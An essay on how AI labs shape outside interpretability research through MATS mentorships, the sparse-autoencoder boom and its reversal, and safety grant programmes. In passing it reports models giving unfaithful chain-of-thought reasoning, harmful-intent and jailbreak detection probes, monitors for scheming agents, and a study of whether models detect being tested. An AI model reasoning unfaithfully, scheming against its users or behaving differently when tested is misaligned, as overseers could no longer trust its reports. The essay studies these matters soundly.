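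Nanda also influences people he turns down. In one 2025 cohort, five who didn't get past the trial found other MATS mentors through it, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at 23 of his trainees who were also in the general Summer 2026 pool. Fourteen of them failed the central screening, but at least one stream ranked eight of those fourteen. No stream ranked any of the 892 other applicants who failed the same screening on the experimental track and whom MATS didn't advance by a special route. Nanda's own stream may account for some of the eight. Either way, passing his test gave people who failed the central screening another route into MATS.

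Research from MATS mentorships isn't always interpretability in the narrow sense. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which MATS lists among its fellows' research, Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and co-authors asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes argued plausibly for "yes" both times, at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for one version of Claude. The test needs only the models' written answers. Nanda and Conmy were among the co-authors.

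### Arthur Conmy and other former fellows

Conmy has been a fellow, a lab researcher and a mentor. He had worked at Redwood Research and published on interpretability before Nanda mentored him. He then joined Google DeepMind, and by August 2025 he was leading its applied interpretability team and reporting to Nanda. He has since moved to Anthropic.

On MATS's page for his stream, Conmy proposes to test interpretability techniques on safety problems and compare them with simpler baselines. He wants fellows motivated to make interpretability useful. He likes to be closely involved, and finds it easier to direct a project than to teach someone to work quickly. His approach is close to Nanda's current one, but Conmy's career is weak evidence that he got it from Nanda. Nanda says Conmy already had several great papers when he arrived. The two then worked together for years at a lab, where each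 could have influenced the other.

Conmy's career is better evidence of how the network perpetuates itself. He is a former fellow of Nanda's at another lab, and he interviews people from Nanda's trial whom Nanda doesn't take on, so someone who narrowly misses a place with Nanda may get one with Conmy. This is good for the applicant, but it makes comparing people who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one less useful for measuring the effect of mentoring, because some who missed out end up with a very similar mentor.

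Sara Price, a fellow in the 2024 extension, now leads Anthropic's alignment training work and mentors in its MATS stream.

Few of Price's contemporaries moved to labs so quickly. Mentors of the Winter 2023-24 cohort thought that 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a lab safety team within a year. MATS followed up with 18 of the fellows who had stayed for the extension, about five months after it ended. Most had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. One of the 18 had taken a technical job outside safety at a lab. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing doctorates and three had no job. The hope of a lab job may therefore influence many more fellows than get one, though Price's later success suggests that five months was too soon to judge.

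MATS reports that 75% of alumni across the whole programme who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded startups in the field. It doesn't say how many work at frontier labs. In an earlier MATS survey, 49% of 72 alumni were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only 46% of the alumni surveyed had replied, and those with good career outcomes may have been more likely to respond. Counting two late replies, three alumni said they worked on making AI more capable, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team.

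Alumni have also started organisations outside the labs. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. He later became one of the advisers who help choose MATS mentors.

### Do mentors pass on judgement or their own taste?

Fellows' accounts strongly suggest that they absorb their mentors' views. One told MATS that "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" was the most valuable part of the programme. Another described picking up a picture of the field from seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties. A Winter 2023-24 fellow said a mentor's advice on research directions had made their work far more valuable than anything they would have done alone.

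Fellows in that cohort who complained about their mentors often said they had too little direction. One enjoyed the intellectual freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved, and another felt left mostly alone with an open-ended topic. These complaints are evidence against the view that MATS mentors impose their agendas, but MATS ran the surveys itself, and many respondents still needed their mentors' support. Fellows who have come to share a mentor's taste also have no reason to complain about it.

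The argument for judgement is that it transfers between topics. Someone who learns to look for alternative explanations, or to try a simple method first, can use those habits to question the mentor's favourite technique as easily as to defend it. Nanda's selection of fellows gives this some support, since he takes complete beginners as well as established researchers. Five of the eight fellows in one 2025 cohort had minimal interpretability experience.

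The argument that mentors shape taste is that people learn what a good problem looks like from examples. The mentor supplies the examples, scores the applicant's attempt at one and later decides whether to endorse an extension. Other parts of the process add to the effect, since distant experience lowers an applicant's central score and MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly linked to selection.

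If mentors mainly passed on their own interests, their fellows should go on to similar work. Conmy did, but Hoogland, a fellow under Evan Hubinger, did not. Hubinger, who had praised *Zoom In* in 2020 and now leads a team at Anthropic, ran a stream on deceptive AI. During the programme Hoogland became interested in how networks develop as they train, and went on to co-found Timaeus to study that. One of its founders told MATS that something like this agenda would probably have appeared without the programme, but more than a year later. Two careers are too few to show whether mentors mainly pass on their own interests, and MATS has published no count of how often former fellows leave their mentors' topics.

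A mentor's taste probably has its largest effect at admission. When MATS asked Winter 2023-24 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% said alignment research without a mentor, 21% said a technology job unrelated to alignment, and 13% said taking classes. Only 13% expected to be doing alignment research with a mentor. Most fellows, then, weren't leaving another supervisor's agenda for a lab researcher's, and for many, the MATS mentor's agenda was the first they had worked on.

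## 2023 to 2025: outside researchers take up sparse autoencoders and a lab steps back

If labs shape what outsiders work on, that work should change when a lab changes its mind about a method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly changed its mind about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, when it announced that it was turning to other work. Outside researchers had begun using SAEs on language models in 2022, and the labs had then helped make them the field's most fashionable method.

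### What the method promised

An SAE turns activations, *h*, into features, *z*, and then back again. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version with two steps:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Wᵀz

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each feature is either off or on with some strength. Each row of *W* is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction, *ĥ*, is the sum of these directions, weighted by the strengths in *z*. Training minimises the standard objective, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, in which the sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every row at 1 because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

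A small example shows why this might turn up meaningful directions. Suppose *h* is (3, 3). Two features that point along the axes can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 3, which add up to 6. One feature that points along the diagonal can do the same with a strength of 3√2, or about 4.2. Training penalises the total strength, so if activations often point along the diagonal, it favours giving that direction its own feature. If a model stores a concept as a direction, the penalty therefore encourages the SAE to learn that direction.

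Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to label examples or know in advance which concepts to look for, and this was their great attraction. Some researchers hoped eventually to list every feature in a model to guarantee that it would never do anything dangerous, which Cunningham and colleagues called an ambitious dream.

However, the formula makes features too weak. If a feature's true strength is *a* and nothing else is active, the SAE minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2 instead of *a*. The formula also doesn't determine how to divide up a concept. In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a comic song about interpretability, Chris Potts of Stanford (2026) points out that the penalty is the same whether a concept sits in one feature or is split across several with the same total strength. So even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the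 SAE has found the model's own concepts.

### Outsiders answer a lab's question

The basic idea is older than today's language models. Potts traces it to course notes from 2011, and in 2017 academics used an SAE to find readable dimensions in word vectors, which represent single words as lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers took an interest after Anthropic published a 2022 paper on superposition, which suggested dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as one of several ways to separate overlapping features.

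Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, working at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They built artificial activations from twice as many known features as dimensions and trained an SAE on them. To their slight surprise, the SAE recovered the features almost completely, even when it had several times more features than the data contained. Their results on a small language model were harder to interpret. They published early so that others could build on the work.

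Others quickly replicated Conjecture's result. One group released its code because Conjecture's was proprietary. That group's post, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reports that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the result.

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues reported results from applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had GPT-4 describe each feature from passages that activated it, then tested whether another model could use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. Their features scored far better than those from older statistical methods in early layers, but hardly better in the last layer. The SAEs also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text,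 from 25 to 40. Still, one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so almost anyone could try the method.

Anthropic published its own study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), on 4 October. The team examined a model with only one layer and 512 neurons, but trained SAEs on 8 billion activations and extracted up to 131,072 features. They then looked for the same features in a second model trained from a different random start. The median feature had a counterpart whose activity correlated with it at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggested that the features weren't just accidents of one training run. The team also looked hard for a simple number that would show whether an SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory.

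Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was still trying several approaches. They also said that Anthropic's superposition paper had prompted the outside work, and Sharkey's group had said much the same. The outside researchers had chosen the method themselves to answer a question that a lab had posed.

Cunningham's team received little funding from frontier labs. Members of the team had support from MATS, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied computing through EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. OpenAI gave credits for the automatic descriptions, and its researchers had invented the scoring method and offered advice. Nobody on the author list worked at a frontier lab, but in 2024 Cunningham co-authored Anthropic's next large SAE study.

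### The boom of 2024

That study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The study's best-known result was Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified features for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in every answer.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed new SAE designs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe the main ones in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. OpenAI's TopK version keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input. Google DeepMind's gated version computes separately which features are on and how strong they are, and its JumpReLU version learns a threshold for each feature. All three offer a way to avoid the weakening that the original penalty caused.

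Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs for its open Gemma models. Using the company's reported computing figures, Potts estimates that retraining them would cost $210,000 to $350,000, three to five times the $70,000 grant that had supported Nanda's independent research. Outside researchers could now download SAEs that few of them could have afforded to train, but only for the models Google DeepMind had chosen. An outside group released a similar collection, Llama Scope, for one of Meta's models.

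The field was small enough for one lab's choices to matter a lot. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, and its own team filled 17 of them.

Potts recalls that from about May 2024 to March 2025, people used "mech interp" to mean only SAEs. Some junior researchers were baffled to hear that other approaches existed. In August 2024, Potts warned that the field was converging too early, since SAEs had no record of practical success. Potts blames Golden Gate Claude for the rush to SAEs, and objects that Anthropic never compared it with prompting a model to talk about the bridge.

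Potts has a stake in this argument, since he develops rival methods and co-wrote a benchmark on which SAEs did badly, and he admits to some sour grapes about the attention Anthropic gets. Other researchers confirm that SAEs were dominant but date their rise earlier. In early 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs had been the hot topic for a year and a half, which puts the start around the time of the two 2023 papers, well before Golden Gate Claude.

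### Google DeepMind's test

In 2024 researchers mostly judged SAEs by how small a reconstruction error they could achieve with a given number of active features. In a post of 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent, which means that a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. The user might have disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

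The team expected SAEs to do well here. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The team built a training set of 4,046 examples. They took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

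The linear probe, which used one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. The team scored it by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

SAE probes did worse. A probe that used the single best feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected SAEs to do especially well. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

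The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This barely mattered on familiar prompts, where the loss was 0.002 or less. On unfamiliar prompts, the loss was 0.048 for the original Gemma Scope SAEs and 0.039 for those with the extra training. This suggests that the SAEs were discarding information about harmful intent, although it doesn't show why.

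SAEs did help the team clean up its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways before the comparison. The linear probe also benefited from this cleanup, so the test was slightly unfair to SAEs.

The team announced that it would deprioritise basic research on SAEs for now, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. In hindsight, it wasn't sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this one task. It said its own results would not have been enough to make it change direction, but results from other projects, on other tasks, had helped to persuade it.

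The team gave a firmer verdict in December 2025. It said it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and would have progressed faster by testing them on practical tasks from the start. It still considered them a powerful way to discover unexpected things inside a model, but didn't think they were useful enough to justify the amount of work the field had put into them.

### The results that persuaded the team

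Smith and colleagues pointed to three other negative studies. Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy (2024) tried to make a model forget selected knowledge by suppressing SAE features, with mixed results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones across many datasets, including under conditions they expected to favour SAEs, and found no consistent advantage for the SAE probes. AxBench, the benchmark that Potts co-authored at Stanford, tests how well different methods can steer a model's output. Simple baselines beat SAEs on it, and on the basic version of the task no method that edits a model's internals did better than prompting.

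Of these, only AxBench was clearly independent of Google DeepMind. Conmy worked there, as did Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, two co-authors of the probing study. Kantamneni and Engels did that study in Nanda's MATS stream. So some of the work the team cited as outside confirmation came from its own members and fellows.

That doesn't make the findings wrong, and researchers without those ties also found problems. A Microsoft-led group reported in 2024 that strengthening a model's refusal features could damage unrelated abilities. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* showed that common measures of SAE quality gave similar scores for trained language models and for networks with random weights. A random network hasn't learned any concepts, so those measures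 can't be good evidence that SAEs find what models have learned.

Not all the other labs drew the same conclusion, so an outsider who wanted to follow the labs in the spring of 2025 would have had to choose between them. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each feature's highest value across a whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a similar idea and found that it didn't systematically beat a better ordinary probe. At about the same time, Anthropic shifted its attention to transcoders, which later became the basis for attribution graphs. A transcoder approximates the computation that part of a model performs, while an SAE approximates the model's activations at one point. Smith and colleagues thought transcoders were also unlikely to be a major advance.

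### What outsiders did next

There are no good published counts of SAE papers by year. The closest is a count for the whole field in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), which found 3 publications on "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science database for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. These numbers are low partly because much of the work appeared on forums, company websites and preprint servers.

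The table below is a rough sample of SAE papers from the reference list in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey. It includes the entries from Abdaljalil to Zhao whose titles mention SAEs, except other surveys, and gives the date of the version the survey cites.

| Year | SAE papers | With a co-author at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 5 (42%) |
| 2025 | 38 | 4 (11%) |
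| 2026, to about September | 37 | 0 |

The sample covers only work on language and closely related systems, and omits papers whose titles don't mention SAEs, such as *Towards Monosemanticity*. Lab mentors who weren't authors don't appear in it either. Some papers counted under 2025 first came out in 2024, including OpenAI's TopK study.

Even so, papers with no lab co-author rose from 7 to 34 and then 37, while papers with one fell to zero. Nanda co-authored seven of the nine lab papers, so lab co-authorship in this sample came mostly from one team and the people it worked with, and it ended after that team lost interest.

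Publishing delays can explain some of the outside papers from 2025, since work on them may have begun before Google DeepMind's announcement. Delays are a poor explanation for the 2026 papers, because several of them first appeared as preprints that summer. Outside researchers generally did not follow the lab in dropping SAEs. But the paper count doesn't show whether SAEs' share of interpretability research shrank, because the whole field was growing.

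Labs may still have influenced the outside researchers who kept working on sparse autoencoders after one lab stepped back. Many academics may have taken up the method because of the excitement that labs created in 2024, then needed a year or two to learn it, run experiments and get through peer review. Gemma Scope also remained available to download.

The dispute seems not to have affected some recent papers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still describes SAEs as one of mechanistic interpretability's central techniques. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls them a core tool and adds a collection of trained SAEs for three Qwen3 models.

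Other researchers kept working on SAEs for reasons that took the negative results into account. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that most of the failures came from using SAEs to act on concepts that researchers had already chosen, such as harmful intent. For those concepts, a researcher can label examples and train a probe. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as when auditing a model or searching a large collection of text for patterns. The first version of the argument came out in mid-2025, soon after Google DeepMind's post, in which Smith and colleagues also expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, give similar advice.

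This is a sensible division of labour, but discovery is harder to test than detection. The question-mark feature is a good example of an SAE revealing something researchers hadn't thought to look for. But Kantamneni and colleagues found they could spot similar dataset flaws by reading the passages that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

In 2026, independent groups were still reporting results both for and against SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to AxBench and used labelled examples to choose and name SAE features. The SAEs then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning used as the reference method. This improves on the original AxBench result, but part of the appeal of SAEs was that they were supposed to need no labels. On another benchmark, which tests whether researchers can control the language a model answers in, a simple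 steering vector scored 84.5 and an SAE version of it scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers of the model, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) returned to artificial data with known features, the kind of test that had started the trend. Its SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features, whereas Sharkey's group had recovered nearly all. The results of such tests depend heavily on their setup. In another 2026 experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features when it kept 20 features per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. Researchers don't know the right setting for a real language model because they have no list of its true features to check against.

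### Following the lab or following the evidence

The labs' papers, demonstrations and free SAEs, along with an elegant theory, explain the boom better than shared evidence of their usefulness does. The method also gave newcomers something easy to measure, since anyone could propose a new design and show that it had a lower reconstruction error. By early 2025 there were some promising applications, but according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, each was a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying quality. There were also surprisingly few negative results, probably because few people had run the comparisons.

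The evidence explains the retreat much better. Several groups at different organizations tested SAEs on different tasks and mostly found that simpler methods worked as well or better. A careful researcher could have reached the same view by spring 2025 without knowing about Google DeepMind's decision.

The evidence doesn't so easily explain when opinion changed. Potts says that most negative evaluations had little influence until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and that opinion then changed abruptly, and by more than the results justified. If so, labs affected which findings outsiders took seriously, even when the labs hadn't produced them. But this is one person's recollection. AxBench, the study of random networks and the probing paper all came out within about three months of Google DeepMind's announcement, so opinion might have shifted that spring anyway.

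In their *Takeaways* post, Kantamneni and Engels say they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they built a strong enough baseline, which was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win". Their mentor's team had also spent much of the previous year on SAEs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. They were outsiders working in a lab researcher's stream on a method the lab had helped popularise, and their findings helped persuade the lab to stop.

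## 2023 to 2026: grants and fellowships from OpenAI, Google and pooled funds

Outside researchers adopted SAEs with little direct funding from frontier labs. Grants let a company influence outside work more deliberately, because it can announce which topics it will pay for and then choose among the applicants. OpenAI did this on a large scale in December 2023. Developers have also put money into pooled funds, where another body chooses the projects.

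### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI had formed its Superalignment team earlier in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company then trained its models to behave well using human feedback. It argued in its *Superalignment Fast Grants* announcement that this might stop working once models produced work that nobody could reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. It offered $10 million for research on the problem, part of which came from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

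OpenAI offered academic labs, nonprofits and individuals grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped organise the grants, gave a deadline of 18 February 2024 in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the deadline.

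OpenAI's $10 million was a lot of money for the field, more than three times the cost of giving 40 interpretability researchers a grant the size of Nanda's. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. But OpenAI's money had to cover many topics, and would have paid for only five awards of the maximum size.

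OpenAI named interpretability as one of three main research directions and described it with two questions: how can we understand a model's internals, and can we use that to build an AI lie detector? The first question is broad enough to include ambitious interpretability. The second is narrower, since a good probe might detect lies without anyone understanding the rest of the model.

The first direction on the list was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor. *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the team itself using a weaker model to guide a more advanced one. So OpenAI was partly paying outsiders to join research it had already begun, though it also invited work on honesty, robustness and many other subjects.

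No full list of winners seems to be public, so outsiders can't work out how much of the money went to interpretability. Acknowledgements in papers could identify some grantees, but not grantees whose projects failed or applicants OpenAI rejected. A project's topic is not a reliable guide to who funded it either. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page lists a project by Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley that uses weak-to-strong generalisation to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. It looks like the kind of work OpenAI wanted in 2023, but the nonprofit FAR.AI funded it with money from Open Philanthropy.

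OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. If OpenAI kept to its timetable, it chose the grantees about two months before dissolving the team. A student on a one-year fellowship would then have had most of the year left, with no more reason to please the team and no chance of another grant from it.

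OpenAI doesn't seem to have held a second round. Its later direct grants have included up to $2 million for an unrelated subject, AI and mental health. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports that the company's own experts reviewed more than 1,000 applications.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

In April 2026 OpenAI invited outsiders to apply for the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which it calls a pilot (OpenAI, 2026). The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors. By the end, each fellow should have produced a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

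Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Constellation also appears to handle some of the administration, since applicants send questions to an address there. It runs its own five-month fellowship, Astra, and reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, nonprofits and government institutes. An OpenAI fellow working at Constellation is therefore likely to hear about more than one lab's agenda.

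OpenAI's priorities for the fellowship are safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents and high-severity misuse, "among others". The list does not include interpretability, which OpenAI had named in 2023.

This is weak evidence that OpenAI has lost interest in interpretability. Gabriel Wu, an OpenAI researcher and one of the mentors on MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* page, lists interpretability first among his specialties. The company may think outsiders are better placed to do other things. It gives fellows credits for its API, the interface through which customers use its models, but no access to its internal systems, so they couldn't train a probe or an SAE on those models.

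Access can't be the whole explanation, though, because a fellow could study a model that anyone can download. Anthropic's fellows also mainly use open models and public APIs, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, and many of them do interpretability research.

The 2023 list also doesn't show that OpenAI paid for any interpretability research, because a topic list shows only what a funder chose to advertise. To learn what the funder wanted, one would have to compare the proposals it accepted with equally good ones it rejected. The fellowship is due to run until February 2027, and its projects will be better evidence than the list.

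OpenAI's list can affect applicants whatever the company meant by it. A student with a half-formed interpretability project might turn it into a project on overseeing agents, or might apply to Anthropic instead, since Anthropic openly invites interpretability work. The second choice would make Anthropic's mentors a little more important to the field.

OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which made some people suspicious. The timing proves little, since OpenAI could hardly have arranged mentors, office space and an application process in a few hours. The Next Web also made a better criticism, that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety at arm's length and does nothing to rebuild teams inside the company. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External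 AI Research* adds that OpenAI didn't explain how fellows' findings would affect decisions about its products.

### Google's student posts and fellowships

Google has influenced outside interpretability research mostly through Nanda's MATS stream and the free SAEs in Gemma Scope. According to Campus Technology, Google and Google DeepMind also run student researcher posts and fellowships that put outsiders on their research teams for several months. These programmes cover AI broadly, and Google doesn't always describe their safety-related work as alignment research.

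A student on one of these teams is closer to an intern than to an independent researcher with a grant. The team's interests are bound to influence the project a great deal, probably more than a funder's topic list would. But this influence is hard to measure, because a study of a model's internals can come out of a general research placement whose name doesn't suggest such work, and a count of safety fellowships would miss it.

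### The AI Safety Fund

Google has also given money to the pooled AI Safety Fund, along with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four companies, which founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The companies and their partners together provided over $10 million.

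The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, which separated the companies from the choice of projects. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. A developer that gives to the fund still doesn't choose projects alone, but its own trade association now manages the money, so the separation is much weaker.

The fund has put little emphasis on interpretability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that received more than $5 million in total, an average of about $450,000 each. None of the project titles mentions interpretability. The projects include an automated way to probe AI systems for biological risks, several tests of what AI can do in cybersecurity, and a study of how groups of AI agents punish one another.

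The nonprofit Apollo Research had experience studying model internals, having compared linear probes with SAE probes for detecting deception, but the fund paid it to build "black box" monitors for scheming. These monitors check whether an AI agent is secretly working against its users, without examining the agent's internals.

The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. An interpretability researcher would have had trouble fitting a project to any of these, except perhaps the evaluation of agents. The reviewers' choices from over 100 proposals therefore don't show that they disliked interpretability. The people who wrote the calls had more effect on the range of methods than the reviewers did. The Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which will leave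 even less room for applicants' own ideas.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a larger and much broader fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It began with over £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That raised the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about 21%. Google isn't on UK AISI's list of backers.

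The fund's priorities range from theoretical to empirical subjects. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability among them, alongside cryptography, game theory, learning theory, cognitive science and several others. Applicants could also propose other topics, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* page referred them to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas. Applicants who consulted those lists could therefore encounter a lab's research agenda through a government website.

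More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains how it chose among them:

1. UK AISI checked who was eligible. Its "Research Sponsors", experts in the relevant fields, then judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity.
2. Shortlisted applicants spent about three weeks improving their proposals with a Research Sponsor, who could suggest changes to the aims, methods and budget.
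3. A panel that excluded the Research Sponsors assessed the full applications, so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write.
4. A selection board made the final decision.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals won funding. The Research Sponsors probably influenced this research more than any company did, because they decided who reached the second stage and then helped rewrite the plans.

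### OpenAI's promise not to influence selection

OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money didn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and would only let UK AISI fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted.

The dates are better evidence for this than the promise is. Short proposals were due on 10 September 2025 and full applications on 15 October, months before OpenAI's contribution became public, so few applicants can have designed a project to please OpenAI. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) announced one award on 10 February, ten days before the government named OpenAI as a backer.

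A rough calculation shows what OpenAI's money did change. If the £27 million were spread evenly over the 60 projects, each would get £450,000:

£27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000

£5.6 million ÷ £450,000 ≈ 12

So OpenAI's contribution could have paid for about 12 projects that might otherwise have missed out.

OpenAI also has a less obvious way to influence the fund, through the advisory board that guides the project's direction and research focus. At the launch, the UK government named as a member Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. The other advisers include a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind and several academics with no obvious tie to a lab, and UK AISI doesn't describe the board as choosing projects. Still, OpenAI's promise covers only its money, and an adviser can affect a fund's call for proposals before anyone applies.

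Advisers' ties to applicants could also be a source of bias. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 awards. UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards.

UK AISI also told applicants that certain funders might add their own scoring to the five shared criteria. It didn't say which funders or what they would score. OpenAI has promised not to influence the process, but it is unclear whether other funders used this rule to do so.

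### How much of it is interpretability

UK AISI's announcement doesn't break down the 60 awards by field. It describes the winners as coming from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other areas, and gives three examples:

- LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
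- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

None of these is mechanistic interpretability. LawZero comes closest in spirit, but it aims to design a new system that people can read, not to explain an existing one. The ELLIS project, which will pay for five researchers, studies whether models can detect when someone is testing them. Interpretability researchers also study this question, which might be answered with probes or with behavioural tests alone.

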